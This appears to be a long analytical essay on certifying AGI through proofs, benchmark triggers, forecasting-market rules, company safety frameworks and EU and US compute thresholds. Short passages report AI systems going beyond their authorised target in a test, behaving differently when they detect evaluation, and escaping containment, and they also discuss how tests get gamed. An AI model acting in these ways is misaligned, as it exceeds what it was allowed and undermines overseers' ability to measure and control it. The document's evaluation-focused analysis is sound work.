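Majumdar shows that no computable procedure can take the description of an AI system and always determine correctly whether the system is AGI. Such a procedure would have to be *sound*, certifying only systems that are AGI, and *complete*, certifying all of them.

The proof applies the mathematician Henry Rice's 1953 theorem to AGI. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, in every case, whether a given program has it.

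1. Suppose there is a perfect certifier, and let $G$ be a program that is AGI.
2. Take any other program $P$, and ask whether it will ever stop running.
3. Write a new program $Q$. When someone gives $Q$ a task, it first runs $P$ and ignores the output. If $P$ stops, $Q$ then does the task exactly as $G$ would.
4. If $P$ stops, $Q$ behaves like $G$ and is AGI. If $P$ runs for ever, $Q$ never starts on any task, so it is not AGI.
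5. The certifier's verdict on $Q$ would therefore reveal whether $P$ stops. As Turing showed, no program can do this for every $P$, so there can be no perfect certifier.

According to Majumdar, an AI system therefore cannot reliably certify itself or an improved successor as AGI, which would undermine any plan for self-improvement that relied on such certificates. Developers could still improve a system by measuring its progress on particular tasks.

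The proof also has a gap. Majumdar's definition of AGI includes a budget, but step 4 works only if $Q$ has unlimited time. If the budget allows an hour for each task, $Q$ can do the task only if $P$ stops early enough to leave time for it, and anyone can check that by running $P$ for an hour. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit and a computable score, a tester could in principle work out the system's performance on all of them. That might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would not be impossible in the sense of Rice's theorem.

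Even without this gap, the theorem would rule out only a certifier that is right about every possible program. A more cautious certifier could approve the systems it was sure about and answer "don't know" for the rest. The parties could also accept a small risk of error and use a statistical test. For example, a contract might require success on 90 per cent of a specified distribution of tasks, and the tester might draw 400 of them at random and pass any system that succeeds on at least 360. A system that would succeed on 94 per cent of all the tasks fails this test less than once in a thousand attempts, and one that would succeed on 86 per cent passes about once in a hundred. A system very close to 90 per cent is about as likely to pass as to fail. Majumdar argues separately that no finite sample can settle the question reliably for every distribution, and such borderline cases are the reason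 to accept that conclusion. The parties can reduce the number of borderline cases by drawing a larger sample.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a constitutive procedure, because whether a panel has certified a system is a fact about the panel, not about the program's behaviour. The panel could certify one of two programs that behave identically and reject the other. Its ruling cannot be wrong about whether the system is AGI, because under such a contract the ruling is what makes the system AGI. For the same reason, a customer or regulator could not learn from the certificate alone what the system can do.

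## Capability tests as triggers

Two companies that want a procedure with little room for judgement can replace "AGI" in their licence with a test score: "these rights end when one of the licensor's models scores at least 90 per cent on the test in Schedule A." Anyone can compare a score with 90, but the score depends on how testers run the test as well as on the model. Much of the disagreement about AGI therefore becomes disagreement about what Schedule A should say.

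### What the schedule has to fix

- *The tasks.* The name of a benchmark may cover several sets of questions. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both the public and the "semi-private" games of ARC-AGI-3, and its headline scores come from the semi-private ones.
- *The human baseline.* ARC Prize did not select its volunteers for skill at puzzles. Experienced players would have been harder to beat.
- *The pass mark.* Besides the number itself, the parties need a rule for scores that are too close to call.
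- *Tools and budget.* A model may do much better if it can run code, keep notes or spend more money on each task.
- *The tester.* A licensor that tests its own model has an interest in the result and may also correct it later. OpenAI revised five of Astra's published metrics after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so a contract needs a date on which results become final.
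- *Wear.* Questions leak and models improve, and at some point the test no longer measures what the parties chose it for.

Tool use is hard to regulate in a test because people and models use different tools. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to navigate, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols. The human volunteers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

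A budget of "no more than a person would cost" is also ambiguous. ARC Prize paid its volunteers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimated that the energy a player's brain used would cost 0.067 cents per game if priced as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, and a schedule that mentions only "human cost" could mean either.

### How many tasks a pass mark needs

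Suppose a model completes 176 out of 200 tasks, or 88 per cent, and the tasks are a random sample of the ones the parties care about. The parties want to know the model's true success rate, the share it would complete if someone gave it every such task. Statisticians estimate this with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. It extends on each side of the score by roughly

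$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the score and $n$ is the number of tasks. In this example that is 4.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 83.5 to 92.5 per cent. The pass mark of 90 is inside it, and the test has not settled whether the model's true rate is above or below the mark.

Adding tasks narrows the interval only slowly. Narrowing it to one percentage point either way takes about 4,000 tasks, because $1.96^2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12 / 0.01^2 \approx 4{,}057$. If an expert needs a day to write and grade each task, that is about 18 years of one person's work.

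A cheaper solution is to agree beforehand who bears the doubt.

| Rule for a pass mark of 90 per cent | Tasks the model must complete out of 200 | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval must be at or above 90 | 187 | A licensee, or anyone who fears a false alarm |
| The score itself must be at least 90 | 180 | Neither side |
| The interval must reach 90 | 171 | A licensor, or a regulator who fears missing a dangerous system |

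The model that completed 176 tasks passes only under the last rule. The choice between 171 and 187 depends on which mistake is worse, not on what AGI is, and two parties with opposite interests will have to bargain over it.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often are not. If ten questions concern the same spreadsheet, a model that misreads the spreadsheet may get all ten wrong. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 20 groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. They then carry about as much information as

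$$\frac{200}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 54$$

independent tasks, and the margin grows from 4.5 points to about 8.7. Test designers should therefore prefer many unrelated tasks to many variations on a few.

Repeated attempts also make it easier for a model to pass by luck. A model whose true success rate is 88 per cent has about a 23 per cent chance of scoring 90 per cent or more on 200 random tasks. If the licensor can try six times with fresh tasks and submit the best result, the model's chance of passing rises to about 79 per cent. The schedule should limit the number of official attempts, or require the licensor to register each attempt in advance and average the results.

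Perfect results also need careful interpretation, especially when the trigger concerns something rare and dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its product, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. If a model has no failures in $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because a model with that rate would have a clean record 5 per cent of the time. A hundred clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. A tester would need about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

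### Two scores for one model

In the Standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra in both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

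| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

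With a pass mark of 90 per cent, Astra passes in all six adapter runs and in none of the six standard runs. With a pass mark of 99 per cent, it passes in only one of the twelve. A limit of $20,000 per run would exclude two adapter runs and all six standard runs, which cost more because Astra could not reuse its earlier reasoning.

Suppose the two companies had signed their licence in June 2026 and written only "90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3". The licensee would have had a good argument that 62.7 was the score that counted, because official scores at the time came from a standardised set-up without settings specific to one provider. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

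The licensor could have relied on a dispute from July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran the model with two features of its programming interface, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old context. The model scored 38.3 per cent, above the 30.2 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. Astra's 99.9 per cent would count under that rule.

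Many researchers objected that developers of rival models can't use the adapter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That is a good objection to using the adapter score to rank companies. It matters much less for a licence covering one company's models, where the issue is what those models can do for customers, who can use the same features. The adapter score is probably better evidence of that, although the wording of the June licence alone favours the standard score. A judge could reasonably accept either score. ARC Prize now reports both with labels, so the parties to a new contract can specify which one they mean.

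### A test of paid work

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, comes closer than a game score to testing whether a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, each requiring a product such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

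The headline figure usually combines wins and ties. In OpenAI's first results, the best model won or tied slightly less than half the time, and in December 2025 the company reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported no such figure for Astra, so EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) leaves open whether that model meets the charter's standard.

Counting ties as successes matters if the contract uses the word "outperform". A model that wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 45 has a headline score of 55 per cent, although graders preferred the human's work more often than the model's. The score also does not measure how bad the losses are. A lawyer who writes nine excellent briefs and invents a precedent in the tenth may lose the client, but GDPval would count the tenth brief as just one loss among ten.

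The larger omission is the part of a job that lies outside self-contained tasks. In GDPval, the model receives its instructions and files at the start and hands in one product. An accountant also has to work out what the client wants, notice that a document is missing and change the plan after a phone call. GDPval concentrates on work that people can do at a computer, so it leaves out most physical work. It also does not test whether a system can work for months without supervision, which "highly autonomous" in the charter's definition seems to require. A licence could still use GDPval as its trigger, but that trigger would be narrower than the charter's definition.

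OpenAI did publish other results on professional work for Astra. Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which uses complex tasks in real software, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 and 18.1 per cent. Comparing Astra with people would also require professionals' scores on the same tasks, with the same time and software.

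### Running out of tasks that are easy for people

A fixed test can become less useful once developers train models on its questions. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test, Chollet suggested a criterion that avoids this problem. He said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Developers can't train a model on these tasks beforehand, because nobody has written them yet.

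This is a criterion without a procedure. One example shows that AGI has not arrived, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. To use the idea in a contract, the parties would have to limit the search. For instance, they could hold an open contest for a year, with a large prize for any task that the system fails and that at least 80 out of 100 randomly chosen adults complete within an hour. If nobody wins, the system counts as AGI.

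The result would then depend on how hard people looked. A licensor would like a short contest with a small prize, and a licensee might hire a team to enter. Chance could also produce a winner. Suppose entrants submit 1,000 tasks, the system can do each of them 90 per cent of the time, and the judges give it three attempts at each. It fails all three with a probability of one in a thousand, so the chance that at least one task wins by luck is

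$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The judges could prevent most of this by testing each apparent winner again on new versions of the same task.

They would also have to decide how much one gap should matter. If a system could do everything people find easy except read an unusual kind of clock, it would not count as AGI under the strict criterion, perhaps for years. A contract could allow a few such gaps, but then someone would have to judge whether two winning tasks reveal the same gap or different ones. But the criterion covers only what ordinary people find easy, so a system could meet it without being able to do an expert's job.

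The ARC tests are the closest thing to such a search, since each new version is designed to expose a gap that remained after the last. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own successors. Most people would not find either easy. This may mean that simple tasks that AI can't do are getting harder to find, at least among on-screen puzzles, though the organisers may just find the harder subjects more interesting.

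### How forecasting sites settle the question

Forecasting sites have had to write procedures for identifying AGI because their questions must eventually be answered. Metaculus has two well-known questions of this kind. The weaker one requires a single system to pass a modest version of the Turing test, do well on school-level mathematics, resolve ambiguous pronouns in deliberately tricky sentences, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen.

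In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as reportedly met, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the three successes to three different models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the question requires a single unified system. Nobody had much practical reason to teach a leading model an Atari game under the required conditions, so the date of "weakly general AI" might depend on when someone tries.

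The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine. The system must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, average at least 90 per cent on a large public set of exam questions, and solve programming problems. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the rules. They allow a single Turing test to suffice if Metaculus administrators consider it well designed, so even this detailed procedure depends on someone's judgment.

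Both questions were still open around the middle of 2026. The median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger one. In February, the median for the stronger question had been April 2033. A company's announcement of AGI does not automatically change either date, and a score on ARC-AGI-3 does not count towards either question. Metaculus also has questions that count from the date of AGI, such as what share of Americans will have jobs five years later (the median was 39.7 per cent). If the AGI date is wrong by three years, forecasters will be graded on employment in the wrong year.

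Prediction markets often avoid the problem by having people bet money on an announcement. According to *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page by the wallet provider Solflare, a market on the exchange Kalshi requires a company to state officially and explicitly that it has achieved AGI. "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. In June 2026 traders put the chance of such a statement before 2030 at 71 per cent. That is a forecast of what companies will say, and a company could make it come true with a press release.

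The rule is clear about which words count but less clear about who must say them. Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" at an official briefing, but Axios reported that he described OpenAI reaching AGI as his personal belief. On a strict reading, that is not an official announcement. Jensen Huang's statement that "AGI has arrived" more clearly fails to qualify, because he did not say that Nvidia or any other named company had achieved it. His earlier statement, "We've achieved AGI", is harder to judge, since "we" could mean Nvidia or the whole industry.

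A second Kalshi market covers only OpenAI. Its only condition is that OpenAI announces it has attained AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI", according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. The rival exchange Polymarket has a similar question about an announcement before 2027, but its rule relies on several sources without specifying which prevails if they conflict, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. Betting did not stop immediately after Brockman's remark on 3 September. Four days later, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still advertised what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027.

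Smaller markets have had more basic problems. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the person who was to judge *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and traders had to discuss which other market's criteria to adopt. Another Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, required agreement among "industry experts". One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased, and asked for a test instead. In a third, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders put the chance at 76 per cent that the market's creator will not consider the system that meets the Metaculus criteria to be AGI. They evidently regard those criteria as evidence of AGI rather than as its definition.

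Markets on simpler events show other ways a contract can fail. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, by an investor in the industry, describes a bet on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. In another bet, on when a US government shutdown would end, traders who picked the right day lost because the result depended on an agency's website, which the agency updated a day late. A benchmark's public leaderboard could also be edited or updated late, so a contract should instead refer to a signed report from the tester and give each side time to challenge errors.

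Even a forecaster who writes and grades a question alone can find its wording unclear. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster first thought events had clearly refuted the prediction, then found the matter more ambiguous.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

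The leading AI companies already attach consequences to capability tests, though their triggers concern specific dangers and mostly don't use the term AGI. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. The company's testers use lower "alert thresholds", which should give them warning before a model reaches a critical level. This margin allows for uncertain measurements and the time between rounds of tests.

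In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold for them. It acted because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. In terms of the earlier table, the interval had reached the mark. A licensee would never agree to lose its rights on that basis, but it makes sense for a safety rule because unnecessary protections do far less harm than a missed danger.

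OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability illustrates all four parts of a trigger. The 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework sets the *criterion*. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. This criterion is more specific than "AGI", but "many" and "well-defended" still leave room for judgement.

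The *evidence* includes tests, and on some of them Astra scored at or near the maximum. OpenAI reports that it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. A perfect score shows that a model can answer the hardest questions on a test, but not how much more it can do, so the score alone can't distinguish a model just below the Critical level from one far above it. The framework therefore also provides for experts to investigate more closely. Goldstuck reports that OpenAI concluded that Astra met the criterion, the first of its models to do so.

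Under the framework, the *decider* is OpenAI itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. An outsider who disagreed with the rating would have no right of appeal. But a Critical rating is credible because it loses OpenAI sales and causes delays. A declaration of AGI under the old Microsoft agreement would have lacked this credibility, since it could have saved the company money. A low rating is also less reassuring, because OpenAI benefits from it.

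The *consequence* was a set of restrictions rather than a ban. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. After further tests, OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a few trusted users. The rest of Astra went first to a limited group of organisations and was due within days to reach all ChatGPT customers on the paid plans OpenAI listed. A trigger with several levels of response is easier to use than one that ends a contract, because the decider can respond to a doubtful case with a modest restriction. According to Live Science, OpenAI later went further and abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

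OpenAI has kept using separate thresholds for separate dangers. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High", the level below Critical, for its ability to improve AI systems, as therandomarchivist notes in *2027*.

### How tests fail

A developer with money at stake will be tempted to train its model for the test. Even without stealing the questions, it could write thousands of similar games or legal briefs and train the model on those. A high score would then reflect that practice and be much weaker evidence of how the model handles new work. Testers usually respond by keeping the questions secret and writing new ones after the developer has finished training the model. They can also compare scores on old and new questions, but small samples make this check less reliable. With 200 questions in each set and scores around 88 per cent, a gap of up to about six points could easily be due to chance.

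Saturation can come sooner than the parties expect. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model that its organisers tested scored below 1 per cent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent. After its successor scored 7.8 per cent in July, Alberto suggested in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-6 Astra did so in September with a custom adapter, so anyone who signed a five-year contract in the spring because the test looked out of reach would have been badly wrong.

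The parties can give the test an expiry date and name someone to write its replacement. But if designers make each new test too hard for current models, no model will ever pass for long, whatever it can do. To prevent this, the contract can tie the new test's difficulty to human performance, for example by requiring that similar volunteers score about the same on it as on the old one.

Poor *elicitation* means that testers fail to get a model's best performance, as when the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. A licensor will always look for a better set-up, so the licence mainly needs limits, such as Chollet's rule about general-purpose settings, and a deadline for submitting improved results. A developer subject to a safety rule has the opposite incentive, because a weak result spares it the restrictions. In that case, the remedy is to give independent testers good tools,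 a generous budget and access to the model without its safeguards, since attackers may eventually find whatever the testers missed. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so evaluators try to make tests realistic and compare the results with the models' behaviour after release.

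## Legal thresholds based on computing power, revenue and official designation

Capability tests require an existing model, and a careless tester may miss what it can do. Lawmakers have therefore mostly relied on numbers that are available earlier and easier to check, such as the computation used to train a model or the company's revenue. These numbers don't measure ability directly, so a law that relies on them can misclassify a model, and laws differ in how they handle such errors.

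### Rules and standards

Lawyers call "keep cooked food below 5°C" a *rule* and "keep cooked food at a safe temperature" a *standard*. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. As with precise and vague contract terms, a rule usually costs more to write and a standard costs more to apply. The cost of applying a standard also recurs, because every café owner has to work out the safe temperature or pay for advice, and a judge has to work it out again in each case.

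A rule can be detailed. A rule about food, for example, could run to forty pages and set different temperatures for fish, rice and soup. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a rule is as a separate choice from when its content is decided.

Let $R$ be the extra cost of writing a rule, $a$ the extra cost of applying a standard in one case, and $n$ the number of cases that arise before the rule goes out of date. If both would lead to equally good decisions, the rule is cheaper when

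$$n a > R.$$

If a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard, but $50,000 less to apply in each case, the rule is cheaper overall after 40 cases. A city's food inspectors may visit that many cafés in a week. Standards suit rare events because there are few cases, and fast-changing ones because lawmakers have to rewrite the rule before many cases have arisen.

A licence that ends when AGI arrives needs only one positive ruling, so this calculation favours a standard, provided the parties trust whoever applies it. A regulator that must classify every large AI model has many more cases and would save a lot of money with a rule, but the rule may be out of date within a year or two. The European Union wrote a standard, added a rule that is usually used in its place, and let a public body correct the result.

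### How the EU classifies a model

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a category called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can be applied without deciding whether a model is AGI. Companies that provide such models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The criterion is that the model has "high-impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the legislators' explanation that these are capabilities matching or exceeding those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard leaves much to interpretation, because it doesn't specify which capabilities count or whether a model qualifies if it matches the leaders at programming but not at biology. It also compares models with each other rather than with people, so an unchanged model can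 stop meeting the criterion when better ones come out.

The proxy is much more exact. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the European Commission, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. In July 2026 the EU amended other parts of the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but the consolidated text of 27 July has the same threshold.

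A company can estimate the figure before training begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, recommend a simple formula for most cases:

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model that are active at each step, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers on 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold. For Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, about 6 per cent below the result of a more detailed calculation.

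A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run starts. The Commission may therefore receive the notice before the model exists, which is earlier than any test score could be available, but it will not yet have a model to examine.

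The company can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so contesting the presumption does not delay them. Because the company can contest it, crossing the threshold is evidence of systemic risk rather than the definition of it.

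The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, or one that a company failed to report. It has to consider a list of criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which includes the model's size, the amount and quality of its training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output it handles, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The list has no weights, so the Commission has to judge how much each criterion matters, for example when a model is popular but mediocre. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose using the number of users more systematically, by setting thresholds above which companies would have to report a model.

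A scientific panel can prompt a designation but cannot make one. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to act. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

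The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a company whose model has been designated to ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. The company must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. One might be that much stronger models have come out, because the criterion depends on what the leading models can do.

| Part of a trigger | What Articles 51 and 52 provide |
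|---|---|
| Criterion | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or an equivalent impact |
| Evidence | Tests and indicators, with a presumption above $10^{25}$ operations |
| Decider | The Commission, which can reject a company's arguments or designate a model itself |
| Consequence | Extra duties of evaluation, risk reduction, reporting and security |

The standard, the proxy and the Commission's power to decide are all in Article 51. The article also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission does this by a *delegated act*, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This is quicker than passing a new law, but the Commission still has to start the process.

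The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Some models were evidently in that category already, probably because their providers had notified the Commission. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but as of early December neither the list nor any designation of a model below the threshold appears to be public.

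Members of the scientific panel took up their posts in June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by late November they had contributed questions to requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, and were still deciding the scope of their first studies.

### State laws and a bill on superintelligence

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets two numerical conditions for its main duties. A developer must have trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers that meet both conditions must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Those with less revenue have lighter duties,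 such as reporting serious safety incidents.

SB 53 doesn't include the EU's right of reply or power of designation. A company above both the computing and revenue thresholds can't get an exemption by showing that its model is weak, and officials can't add a strong model that falls below the computing threshold. The law is easy to apply because it leaves almost no room for judgment. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them, so corrections are slow.

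New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations with one of $500 million in revenue. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 used spending on computing instead of revenue. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model made from one of these by *distillation* (training a model on another model's outputs) if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

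The state laws use revenue to spare small companies the cost of compliance, whereas OpenAI's contract with Microsoft treated $100 billion in expected profit as a sign of what a system could do. A laboratory that trained an extremely capable model with investors' money and sold nothing would stay below the laws' $500 million revenue threshold, however dangerous the model was.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines "artificial superintelligence" by a system's capabilities. The system must be able to work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings and in pursuit of broad aims. It must match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It must also have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that could easily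 be modified to meet these conditions would count too.

The second condition, that a system match or exceed people at most tasks, is close to what many researchers mean by AGI. It leaves open the same questions as OpenAI's charter, such as which people to compare the system with and how to count the tasks. The third condition requires a forecast of how the system might alter itself. The bill requires all three conditions, so a system that outperformed every expert but could not alter itself would not be a superintelligence.

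These gaps matter less than they would in a licence, because no company would gain or lose rights when its system met the definition. The bill would set up a federal testing programme, which would, among other tasks, prepare options for Congress in case superintelligence seemed likely, including nationalisation. The duty to take part in testing would depend instead on computing power, and would apply to systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Deploying a system in breach of that duty would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

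### A small capable model and a large harmless one

A company could train a model with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations that is as capable as a rival's model trained with $10^{26}$. It could distill the model from a larger one, or let it reason for longer when answering each question, which adds nothing to the training total. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, three years of progress would also be enough, reducing $10^{26}$ operations to about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$.

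The small model falls below the computing thresholds in both the EU and California. The EU can still designate it, but California would have to change its law to cover it. New York's June 2025 wording would have covered the model if the company had spent more than $5 million distilling it from a large enough model, but not if the company had used a better training method instead.

It is also debatable how much computation the small model used, because the EU counts the "cumulative" amount, which could include part of the training of a large model whose outputs the small one learned from. Erben and colleagues offer guidelines for known techniques, but they expect new methods to make the boundaries unclear again. They also warn that any fixed definition encourages developers to design systems that technically comply but avoid its purpose.

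The opposite mistake is to include a large model that is harmless. These laws cover only models with broad uses, so a program that only forecasts the weather would not count, however much computation it used. A more realistic case is a chatbot trained in 2024 with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which was among the best at the time and is now mediocre. It falls below California's higher threshold, but in the EU its provider has to notify the Commission and then persuade it that the model is no longer close to the most advanced.

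More and more models will be in this position if the threshold doesn't change. Erben and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year. If the largest run in 2023 used about $10^{25}$ operations, then at that rate the largest in 2026 would use 64 to 125 times as many. The criterion would have moved with the leading models, away from the fixed threshold used as its proxy.

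Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$ and reviewing it twice a year. France and Germany had also pressed for a higher threshold, partly to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April, the Commission had not committed to a change, though tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

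A higher threshold would exclude more harmless models but miss more small, capable ones, while a threshold low enough to catch the small ones would also include many old models. No single value avoids both mistakes, because computation and ability are not correlated closely enough. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises such one-dimensional thresholds as a departure from the rest of the AI Act, which depends more on what a system is used for than on how it was built.

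A threshold that moved automatically would help account for growth in the computing power used for training. The EU could, for example, set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. But developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law would cover them, and leading laboratories could influence the threshold by choosing when to reveal the size of their runs. It would still miss small models that had become capable through better methods.

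### A reason to look more closely

Computing power is easier to defend as a threshold if it is used only to select models for examination. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of ability over time. Doctors use screening tests similarly, following a positive result with a more careful test instead of immediate surgery.

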